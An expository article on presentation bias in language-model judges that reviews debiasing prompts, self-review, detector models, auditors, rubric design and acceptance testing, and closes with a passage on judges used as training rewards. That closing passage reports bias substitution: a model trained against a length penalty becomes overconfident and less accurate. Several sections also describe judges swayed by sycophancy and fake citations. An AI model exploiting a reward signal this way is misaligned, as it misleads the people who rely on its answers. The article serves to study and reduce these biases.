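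This method beat the best alternative by 3.1 to 16.4 points across three benchmarks and five judges. It clearly helps with criteria that a single role would miss. But for presentation, Shen and colleagues' treatment of overlap seems safer. The educator and linguist roles are both likely to produce a criterion for clear writing, and all five roles come from the same model.

Matched pairs can show which criteria are faulty. The judge applies the rubric to both versions in each pair, and the verdicts are counted separately for each criterion. If the markdown versions meet a criterion far more often than the plain ones, that criterion either rewards layout or is vague enough for layout to sway the judge. Unless the task asked for that layout, the rubric's author should delete the criterion or make it more specific.

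### Faults that no criterion covers

An answer can meet every criterion and still be bad as a whole. Consider this one:

> Air pressure is lower in Denver, so water boils there near 95 °C. Water boils at 100 °C wherever you are. Pasta cooks more slowly in cooler water, so it needs a few extra minutes.

The answer meets all four positive criteria in the Denver rubric and gives no false cause for the slow cooking, so it scores 1.00 despite contradicting itself. Claim checking would mark the second sentence as false but count it as only one error among several claims. Neither method would penalize an answer that spent three paragraphs on the history of pasta and put the explanation in its last line. A rubric can include "contradicts itself" as a negative criterion, and "puts the main cause first" if the order matters to the user. The judge needs to see the whole answer to apply either criterion.

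Some criteria also depend on others. Advice to cook the pasta longer is worth little if its explanation is wrong, yet a weighted sum gives the advice full credit. Chen, Han and colleagues call this false credit, which arises when a rubric ignores prerequisites. In the Denver rubric, the cooking-time criterion could count only if the answer also meets the boiling-point criterion.

For some work, a list of criteria misses most of what experts value. Chen, Han and colleagues cite JudgmentBench, a set of expert legal tasks. Rubric scores on these tasks correlated with the true quality ranking at only 0.150, compared with 0.908 for pairwise comparison. They also note that rubrics separate poor answers from acceptable ones better than good answers from excellent ones, since two good answers often meet the same criteria. A pairwise judge could break such ties, but presentation also sways it most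 when answers are close in quality.

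## Telling the judge to ignore style

The cheapest remedy for presentation bias is an extra instruction in the judge's prompt. It can be a general line, a warning about one bias, or a request that the judge review its own verdict. For the Denver question, the wording might be:

| Variant | Wording | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| General line | "Choose the answer that correctly explains why pasta cooks slowly in Denver. Length, formatting and tone must not affect your choice." | None |
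| Named warning | "Watch for confidence bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because it sounds certain. Certain answers and hedged answers can both be right or wrong. Compare what they claim about boiling water." | None |
| Self-review | "You chose B. Say whether formatting or a confident tone influenced that choice, then choose again on the physics alone." | One or two |

### A general line does little

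Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, tested a general instruction on Llama 3.1 70B, asking it to be objective and to disregard the length of the answers. In each of 500 math problems, the right answer was a bare number and the wrong one included a paragraph of working. With this instruction, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 57.6%, or seven more correct verdicts. On a similar test of emotional tone, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 85.6%.

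Judges can still penalize style heavily when told to ignore it. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) told two judges not to penalize grammar, writing style or informal language. The judges scored student answers out of 10, along with rewrites meant to keep the same content. Llama 3.3 70B still took an average of 1.90 points off essays rewritten in informal language, and Qwen 2.5 72B took off 1.20. For phrasing typical of non-native speakers, they took off 1.35 and 0.90 points. The same changes had almost no effect on scores in math and programming. The study didn't test the judges without the instruction, so the penalties might have been even larger without it. Some of the penalty may be fair, since turning an essay into slang can weaken its argument.

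### Naming the bias

*The Judge Can Debias Itself*, by Yin, Wu and colleagues at the bank Capital One (October 2026), is the fullest test of the other two variants. It covers three judges and seven biases, with 500 items for each bias. For the fake authority, confident tone and formatting biases, a language model added the feature to the wrong answer and made the right one plain, casual or hesitant. The formatting items are school math problems, and the authority and confidence items come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

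Each cell gives accuracy in percent with the standard prompt, with a warning that named the bias, and after self-review. For answer order, the figures are instead the percentage of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders. The standard prompt already contained a general instruction against bias, so any gain from the warning is beyond what that instruction achieved.

| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
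|---|---|---|---|
| Fake authority | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
| Confident tone | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Emotional tone | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |
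| False majority opinion | 95.4 / 96.8 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 95.8 / 96.2 |
| Order of the answers | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |

The warning greatly helped all three judges resist fake authority, and helped two of them resist a confident tone. It did not help with formatting, where each judge got two to four fewer of the 500 items right. This drop is probably noise, since two nearly identical self-reviews by Claude differed by as many as four items on some biases.

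Self-review beat the standard prompt in 20 of the 21 combinations, compared with 13 for the warning. It raised formatting accuracy for every judge, but only Gemma's gain is clearly more than chance. Gemma's errors fell from 44 to 22. Even if self-review had fixed all 44 and introduced 22 new ones, McNemar's test would give χ² = 21² / 66 = 6.7, which is significant. Claude's errors fell from 12 to 8, which would not be significant however the individual verdicts changed.

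Claude made only 12 formatting errors, so preventing all of them would have gained just 2.4 points. These judges can usually solve school math themselves, so formatting rarely decides the verdict. Formatting had more influence in Zhou and colleagues' harder comparisons and on the equally good answers in *Judging the Judges*. A warning might help in either setting, but Yin and colleagues didn't test it in those settings.

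### Why self-review missed fake citations

With the standard prompt, Claude got 106 of the authority items wrong. The warning corrected 62 of these errors, and self-review corrected 28. The warning also turned about three correct verdicts into errors, while self-review introduced none.

In one example, which Yin and colleagues consider the typical failure, the question is what link Andrew Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet* confirmed. One answer says, hesitantly, that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The other says that Wakefield documented such a link. Claude chose the second. When reviewing its verdict, Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but still called the verdict unbiased because the second answer addressed the question more directly.

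In self-review, the judge has to explain its earlier choice, and it can usually give an explanation that doesn't involve style. With the Denver question, its explanation could be that B gave a definite cause. The warning avoids this problem because it comes before the judge has made a choice to justify.

The wording of the review probably made the problem worse, because the judge was told to report bias only on clear, specific evidence and to answer "No" in ambiguous cases. That protects correct verdicts but leaves many wrong ones in place. Asking "which answer would you choose if neither had a citation?" might correct more of them, because the judge would no longer have to determine whether bias had affected its verdict.

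### When nobody names the bias

Users can only warn a judge about a bias they foresee. Yin and colleagues therefore tried two other versions of self-review on Claude. In one, they asked whether "any systematic bias" had influenced the verdict. In the other, they defined all seven biases without revealing which one they were testing.

| Bias | Standard prompt | Any bias | All seven defined | Exact bias named |
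|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake authority | 78.8% | 80.8% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Length | 94.0% | 94.8% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Formatting | 97.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 98.4% |
| Confident tone | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

They conclude that a general review is nearly as effective as a specific one. This is true for answer order and emotional tone, where the general review did slightly better. But against fake authority it gained only 2.0 points, compared with 5.6 for naming the bias, and for length it gained only 0.8, compared with 4.6. Defining all seven biases recovered most of the difference, so a list of likely biases is a sensible default when the user can't tell which one to expect.

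Results were more mixed in an earlier study, *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), which tested two instructions on five judges, without a second pass. One instruction warned the judge about four specific biases, including authority and majority opinion. The other told the judge to check its reasoning for bias without naming any. The figures are average accuracy with the misleading cue present.

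| Cue and task | No instruction | Four biases named | None named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, chemistry questions | 39% | 53% | 55% |
| Authority, human preferences | 64% | 66% | 65% |
| Majority opinion, chemistry questions | 50% | 48% | 58% |
| Majority opinion, human preferences | 47% | 66% | 57% |

The instruction that named the biases worked much better against the influence of majority opinion on the preference data, but worse on the chemistry questions. Judges also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Fake authority cut DeepSeek-V3's accuracy in chemistry from 51% to 20%, and the warning raised it only to 24%. Neither instruction covered length or formatting.

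### A detector trained on biased verdicts

Yang and colleagues mainly proposed a separate model that checks the judge's verdicts. To train it, they collected verdicts on items with a misleading cue and labelled a verdict biased if the judge had been right without the cue and wrong with it. A large reasoning model wrote an analysis of each verdict, and they kept the analyses that reached the correct label. About 1,670 of these analyses were enough to fine-tune small models as detectors. When the detector reports bias, the judge reads the detector's analysis and decides again.

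The 8-billion-parameter version raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the length test from 56.2% to 94.0%. With the general line, accuracy was 57.6%. The 8-billion-parameter version also raised the average accuracy of eight judges by 37.2 points for length and 8.5 points for emotional tone. Checking a thousand verdicts cost about $2.40.

Most of the benefit came from the analysis. Telling GPT-4o only that a verdict was biased raised its accuracy on the length test from 71.6% to 76.4%, while giving it the full analysis raised it to 91.2%. The analyses often rework the math problem, so the judge also gets a second opinion on which answer is right. That opinion can be wrong, as in one example from Yang and colleagues where the detector calculated 498 minutes and the correct answer was 452. The detector still called the verdict biased, and the judge switched to the correct answer.

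Some judges also resisted correction. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were among the most likely to keep a verdict after the detector had flagged it.

The shorter answer was always right in the length data, so a detector could learn to use length as a shortcut. Yang and colleagues checked for this with a set in which the longer answer was always right. The detector trained only on yes-or-no labels scored zero on this set, while the one trained on analyses still worked.

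The detector transferred less well to new settings. On LLMBar, the 8-billion-parameter version raised the eight judges' average accuracy in the length test only from 68.1% to 69.1%, although a 14-billion-parameter version reached 79.2%. When Yin and colleagues applied the smaller version to their three judges, it helped against fake authority but reduced accuracy in five of the nine combinations of judge and bias where the bias was absent from its training data. Accuracy on formatting bias fell for every judge, from 97.6% to 95.0% for Claude, from 95.2% to 94.0% for gpt-oss and from 91.2% to 88.6% for Gemma.

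New biases can't be the whole explanation, because the detector still made all three judges less consistent when the answer order changed, even though its training had included answer order. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. The detector may work better with the older judges whose verdicts it was trained on.

### A second model as auditor

An auditor can also be an ordinary model with no special training. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave the auditor the question and the first judge's reasoning and answer, then asked for a final verdict. They didn't mention bias to the auditor, because a warning could make it overcorrect. The first judge was always Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 66.5% under fake authority and 65.5% under sycophancy, where the user states a wrong opinion and the judge may agree to please them.

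| Second model | Authority, alone | Authority, as auditor | Sycophancy, alone | Sycophancy, as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 59.0% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 82.0% | 50.0% | 88.0% | 71.5% |

A model that resists bias can still be a poor auditor. Kimi-K2.5 resisted fake authority best when it worked alone, but did much worse after reading Qwen's reasoning. GPT-4o audited authority cases well but made results slightly worse on sycophancy cases. Each figure is based on 200 items, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

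Choosing the best auditor for each of four biases averaged 88.4% accuracy on held-out items, compared with 82.4% for GPT-4o as the only auditor and 80.5% for Qwen with no audit. This selection requires knowing in advance which bias is present. It also offers little to a team that can change judges, since Kimi-K2.5 alone averaged 88.6% on the same four biases over the full set. An audit makes more sense when cost or a contract keeps a team on a weaker judge. The study didn't test length or formatting.

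### Do judges know about bias but fail to use it?

Yin and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned about these biases but don't apply that knowledge until prompted. The Wakefield example partly fits this, because Claude had learned that the paper was fraudulent but still chose the answer that relied on it.

The explanation fits small models less well, because asking them about bias isn't enough for them to detect it. Yang and colleagues asked models to identify the biased verdicts in a set where half were biased. Four untrained reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters were right 46% to 56% of the time, which is about chance. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 reached 76.2%, still below the 81.8% of the trained 8-billion-parameter detector.

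The gains under fake authority could also have a simpler explanation. Suppose a judge can't identify the correct answer to some questions, and the fake citation misleads it every time. If a warning makes it ignore citations, it has to guess, and it will be right on half of those questions. The table compares this prediction with the results.

| Judge | Standard prompt | Predicted if it guesses on its former errors | With the warning |
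|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 89.4% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 75.5% | 74.8% |

The close match doesn't prove that the judges were guessing, because a judge that remembered the relevant fact in half of these cases would produce similar figures. The difference matters in ordinary grading, where citations appear on right and wrong answers alike. There, a judge that can't tell which answer is right won't become more accurate by ignoring citations, and will still be right about half the time after the warning.

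Asking the judge each question without showing it the two answers would help decide between the explanations. If the warning mainly corrects verdicts on questions the judge can answer, it is getting the judge to use what it knows. If it also corrects about half of the wrong verdicts on questions the judge can't answer, much of the gain comes from guessing. On questions where the judge firmly believes the wrong answer, it will do worse than chance with or without the warning.

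### When a warning goes too far

A strong warning to ignore a style can make a judge penalize that style instead of favoring it. Suppose bullet points raise the log-odds that a judge prefers an answer by 1. A perfect warning would reduce this effect to 0, while an excessive one might change it to −0.5.

| Value of bullets | Accuracy with bullets on the wrong answer | Accuracy with bullets on the right answer |
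|---|---|---|
| +1 (no warning) | 73% | 95% |
| 0 (perfect warning) | 88% | 88% |
| −0.5 (excessive warning) | 92% | 82% |

The excessive warning would score best on a test that puts bullets only on wrong answers. Yin and colleagues use this design in their tests of authority, confidence and formatting. They report that self-review didn't turn correct verdicts into errors in the authority test, but the correct answer in that test never had the citation. In their formatting warning, they also tell the judge not to penalize plain answers, but they don't say the same about polished ones.

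Training can over-correct in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that several newer reward models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for long answers, can prefer a concise wrong answer to a correct one. Zhou and colleagues propose training judges on pairs in which the rejected answer has the suspect feature. This reduced bias on their benchmark, but the worse answer in the benchmark also has that feature, so the result can't rule out over-correction.

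Some judges already penalize the features that an instruction would warn them about. In *Judging the Judges*, Claude Sonnet 4 already favored shorter answers, so warning it about length could make its bias worse. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, recommend telling judges to ignore "stylistic flair" but did not test that advice. In their experiment, the average score GPT-4o gave fell from 9.12 to 3.94 out of 10 when an answer contained irrelevant or incorrect references, but only to 8.78 when it was padded. A warning about citations would be unlikely to help such a judge and might lead it to discount genuine sources too.

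It is therefore worth measuring the direction of a judge's bias before writing a warning. The wording should cover both directions and make an exception for any style the user requested. For formatting, it could read:

> Do not favor or penalize an answer for having headings, bullets or bold type. If the question asks for a particular format, check that the answer uses it.

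## Choosing, combining and checking the methods

Nobody seems to have tested all five remedies on the same judges and answers. The broadest comparison is in *Judging the Judges*, where Soumik tried several ways of prompting a judge and adding up its verdicts. The main results cover a basic prompt and four alternatives:

- The rubric prompt has the judge score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before its verdict.
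- The reasoning prompt requires a step-by-step analysis first.
- Position swapping shows the answers in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts disagree.
- The combined strategy merges the rubric and reasoning prompts and runs the result in both orders.

### Better agreement without less bias

The table shows how often each judge matched the human verdict on 400 MT-Bench pairs, and its signed length score on the padded pairs.

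| Judge | Agreement, basic | Reasoning | Combined | Length score, basic | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |

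The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points, the largest gain on MT-Bench. Claude's markdown bias score rose from +0.68 to +0.73, which could be chance, but the bias clearly didn't fall as agreement improved. The reasoning prompt reduced Claude's score to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60, although Gemini's agreement with people barely changed. Choosing prompts by agreement alone would therefore have missed the reduction in markdown bias for both judges.

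Agreement also depends on when a judge declares a tie, because a verdict counts as agreement only if it matches the human label exactly. People labeled 97 of the 400 pairs as ties. Claude declared 98 ties with the basic prompt, 14 with the reasoning prompt and 50 with the combined strategy, so some of Claude's gain in agreement may have little to do with which answers it prefers.

Reducing one bias can increase another. GPT-4o had almost no length preference at first, but favoured longer answers when prompted to reason step by step. Each length score comes from only 50 pairs, but both GPT-4o and Claude shifted towards longer answers with both new prompts. Soumik suggests that the more elaborate prompts lead judges to score the longer answer as more thorough.

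The rubric prompt changed agreement by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and none of the changes were significant. On LLMBar, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%. Position swapping lowered every judge's accuracy there by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The tie rule explains this, because every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie is always wrong. Counting each order as half a verdict would still protect against order effects without discarding a correct verdict.

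*Judging the Judges* is inconsistent about how many improvements remain significant after a correction for making 20 comparisons, giving three in some places and two in others. The two it always counts are the gains from the combined strategy with Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third is Claude's gain from the reasoning prompt, which needs a p-value below 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. It meets that threshold in a regression (p = 0.0009) but not in McNemar's test (p = 0.004).

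Soumik recommends normalizing formatting before judging, or telling the judge to disregard it, but tested neither.

### Which remedy for which task

The following choices combine evidence from separate experiments, so they are starting points to test.

| Task | First remedy | Add | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short checkable answers | A verified short reference answer | A list of acceptable variants | References the judge wrote itself, on hard questions |
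| Long factual answers | Claim checks on the original text | A rubric of essential facts, to catch omissions | One overall grade for the formatted answer |
| Code and math | Unit tests, or a verified final answer | Criteria for the steps, with a fixed deduction for each kind of error | Rewriting, and any converter that alters code or formulas |
| Advice | A rubric written or checked by an expert, including harmful errors | A comparison of rewritten answers when scores are close | A single model answer as the only standard, and deleting hedges |
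| Creative writing | Pairwise comparison of the originals, checked against human readers | A program that checks requested length or form | Stripping, rewriting and reference answers |

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) supports several of these choices. The researchers tested seven models, one of them both with and without a reasoning mode, on documents averaging about 9,000 tokens. A reference raised average accuracy at checking final answers from 54.9% to 81.7%. On one set of research reports, a rubric raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8%. In creative writing, where no suitable references existed, average accuracy was 57.7% with the plain prompt and 57.8% with a rubric.

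One case shows why a rubric for long answers or advice should include the user's central problem. A chemist asked how to simulate an electric field when the orientation of a molecule was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long but spent only a few sentences on the uncertainty. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while people gave it 5.87. Checking the answer's claims wouldn't have revealed this gap, because true claims pass even when they are irrelevant.

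A sentence telling the judge what matters for the task is usually worth adding. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) gave GPT-5.4 such sentences, for example telling it to focus on valid reasoning and a correct final answer in math. This raised its overall accuracy on a benchmark of 1,753 questions from 71.7% to 74.7%, with the largest gain, 12 points, in math.

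### Combining remedies

Two remedies overlap when they supply the same information. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) tested two judges with detailed scoring criteria, a reference answer, both or neither, and measured how closely their scores correlated with human scores.

| In the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |
| Reference only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
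| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Both | 0.666 | 0.641 |

For GPT-4o, the reference answer alone added 0.104 and the criteria alone added 0.151, but together they added 0.179, less than the 0.255 sum of their separate gains. Asking GPT-4o to reason first added 0.065 when it had neither and only 0.002 when it had both. It makes sense to add one remedy at a time and keep the second only if it improves on the result with the first alone.

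Adding a second remedy sometimes makes results slightly worse. In Chen, Dong and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy excluding creative writing was 52.6% with the plain prompt, 55.4% with a rubric, 58.7% with a reference and 57.9% with both. Some prompts containing a long document, a reference and a rubric exceeded the judge's input limit and counted as errors, which may explain part of the drop.

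Lail and Markham also averaged eight scores from the same judge, which raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 81.5%. Accuracy reached 83.6% when they also included the task sentence. Adding a scored example and a second, smaller model brought it to 82.6%, at a higher cost. Much of the gain from averaging may come from breaking ties, which the benchmark counts as wrong. Top scores were tied on 20.4% of questions when the judge scored each answer once, and on 4.5% when eight scores were averaged.

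Averaging scores reduces random variation but not bias, so it can make the answer favored by the bias win more often. Suppose two answers are equally good, bullets add 0.3 points to a score, and the difference between the two scores varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The bulleted answer wins 62% of single comparisons, a signed bias score of +0.24. Averaging eight scores for each answer divides the standard deviation by √8, so the bulleted answer wins 80% of the time and the bias score rises to +0.60. A team that adds averaging should therefore measure bias again, even if the prompt hasn't changed.

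A second judge doesn't reliably fix this, because judges make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined confident errors by Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no text. The language-model judges repeated 96.0% of these errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of the cheaper language models gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. The study didn't measure presentation bias, but several judges that give higher scores to answers with headings would presumably outvote one that doesn't.

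### The order of the steps

Some combinations work only in one order, because a later step can't recover what an earlier one removed.

1. Store the original answer and check it for any format the user requested.
2. Split the original into claims before rewriting it. If the rewriter corrects answer B's boiling point, a claim checker that reads the rewrite will never see the error.
3. Give the rewriter the original, with its formatting. Stripping first can hide which claims a heading limits.
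4. Run the fidelity check before judging, so that nobody is tempted to keep a damaged rewrite because its verdict looks right.
5. Verify the reference or rubric before anyone sees the scores.
6. Adjust scores statistically last, using coefficients estimated after the other remedies.

The last point prevents correcting for the same bias twice. Suppose bullets used to add 1 to an answer's log-odds of winning, and stripping them now removes the whole effect. Subtracting the old coefficient as well would cut the formerly bulleted answer's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 27%.

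### Counting the calls

These are the model calls needed to compare one pair of answers with one judge. Pairwise methods use both orders.

| Procedure | Calls | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, stripping, a warning or an existing reference | 2 verdicts | 2 |
| Self-review | 2 verdicts and 2 to 4 review calls | 4 to 6 |
| Rewriting | 2 rewrites, 2 fidelity checks and 2 verdicts | 6 |
| Ten criteria, one per call | 10 for each answer | 20 |
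| Claim checking, with 12 claims per answer | 2 to split the answers and 24 checks | 26, plus any searches |

A rubric applied in one call per answer takes only two calls. A new reference answer takes one more call per question, plus the time to verify it, and can then be used to grade every answer to that question.

Rewriting answers adds proportionally far fewer calls in a tournament than in a single comparison, because each rewrite can be reused. Ten systems make 45 pairs per question, so the plain pairwise method takes 90 verdicts, two per pair. Rewriting and checking the ten answers adds 20 calls, for a total of 110, and each rewrite is used in nine comparisons. Applying ten criteria separately to each of the ten answers takes 100 calls, about as many as the plain pairwise method.

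The number of calls only roughly indicates the cost. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* notes that using a separate call for each criterion raises the cost far less than it raises the number of requests. The choice of judge often matters more. In Soumik's study, the combined strategy cost about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, and Flash agreed with people slightly more often. In Lail and Markham's study, GPT-5.4 mini with the task sentence and eight scores was as accurate as the full GPT-5.4 with eight scores alone, at about a quarter of the cost. Jev is cheaper still. About 5,000 criterion checks cost $0.063 with Jev and roughly $2 to $20 with the language models.

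When the judge has a reference answer, reducing its reasoning effort may also save money. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort on 600 answers to very hard questions. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, and low effort did about as well as medium. The average is somewhat inflated because the study took the correct label from the judges themselves whenever at least 90% of the combinations agreed.

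### An acceptance test, worked through

An acceptance test sets limits before anyone sees the results. It should require less bias and rule out serious harm to correct verdicts. For length, *One Bias After Another* defines the goal as no difference in reward due to length when answers are equally correct. A judge can meet that goal and still prefer a longer answer that contains more of what the user needs.

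Suppose a company wants to compare two versions of a cooking assistant, but its judge strongly favours markdown. The company has a third model rewrite both answers in plain prose. This first attempt fails, so the company revises the procedure and tests it on new pairs of answers. All figures in this example are invented.

| Measure | Limit set in advance | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
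| Markdown score, 200 matched pairs (people: +0.10) | Within 0.15 of people's score | +0.62 → +0.08 | +0.60 → +0.09 |
| Length score, 200 matched pairs (people: +0.05) | At most 0.10 further from people's score | +0.20 → +0.14 | +0.21 → +0.13 |
| Accuracy, 400 ordinary pairs | Rules out a loss of more than 3 points | 78.0% → 79.0% | 78.5% → 80.0% |
| Accuracy, 300 control pairs | Rules out a loss of more than 5 points | 90.0% → 82.0% | 89.3% → 88.3% |

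In the control pairs, the more formatted or longer answer really is better. Without them, the company would have accepted the first attempt, which nearly eliminates the excess markdown bias and slightly improves ordinary accuracy. On the controls, however, 33 verdicts went from right to wrong and only 9 from wrong to right. With b verdicts lost, c gained and n pairs,

change = (c − b)/n, and

95% margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

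The change is −8.0 points with a margin of 4.1, so the true loss could be as large as 12 points. The company rejects the first attempt.

In 25 of the 33 lost verdicts, the user had asked for a table or checklist and the rewriter removed it. In the second attempt, a program checks the original answers for the requested format and gives the judge a yes or no. The company needs new pairs to test this attempt because it designed the change around failures in the old ones.

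On the new controls, the judge loses 12 correct verdicts and gains 9, a change of −1.0 point with a margin of 3.0, so the worst plausible loss is 4.0 points, which is within the limit. On the ordinary pairs, suppose the judge loses 22 correct verdicts and gains 28, a change of +1.5 points with a margin of 3.5, so the worst plausible loss is 2.0 points. The second attempt passes all four tests, and the company accepts it.

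The limits apply to the worst plausible loss because a fix can do real harm even when the result is not statistically significant, as may have happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro on Soumik's 25 controls. A company with so few controls should collect more before accepting a fix.

When a judge marks single answers as pass or fail, the test should also count wrong passes and wrong fails separately. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, detailed prompts barely changed accuracy, but the share of errors that were wrong passes fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. That shift could favour either cautious or bold systems without showing up in the accuracy figure.

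An accepted procedure needs retesting whenever the judge, rewriter, prompt, rubric or reference changes, because even harmless-looking instructions can make results worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general rules to the prompt of a small model that answered questions from documents, and its passes on a test of citations and content fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. That model wasn't a judge, but changing a judge's prompt carries the same risk. Keeping the test pairs and exact prompts under version control lets evaluators find which change caused a drop.

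### When the grades become rewards

A judge that passes this test can still cause trouble as a source of training rewards, because the trained model will produce answers unlike those in the test. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

where λ sets the size of the length penalty. With no penalty, the model's confidence and accuracy stayed where they had started. With the penalty, its answers became shorter as intended, but they also became overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a test that used only those would have missed the damage.

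Bias substitution occurs when blocking one way to earn undeserved reward pushes the model toward another. A review of 30 published remedies for such biases found that none reported enough evidence to rule it out.

Reducing one bias does not have to increase another. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) corrected a reward model for length and sycophancy at the same time. Both biases fell compared with an uncorrected model, and the joint correction gave the best overall benchmark score, although correcting for one bias alone reduced that bias more.

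Best-of-n selection gives an early warning of a judge's biases without a full training run. A model writes, say, 16 answers to each question, and the judge selects the one it scores highest. If the selected answers are more confident than the average answer but not correct more often, training on this judge will probably make the model overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two different models, either with best-of-n selection or by training them, and recording length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness each time.
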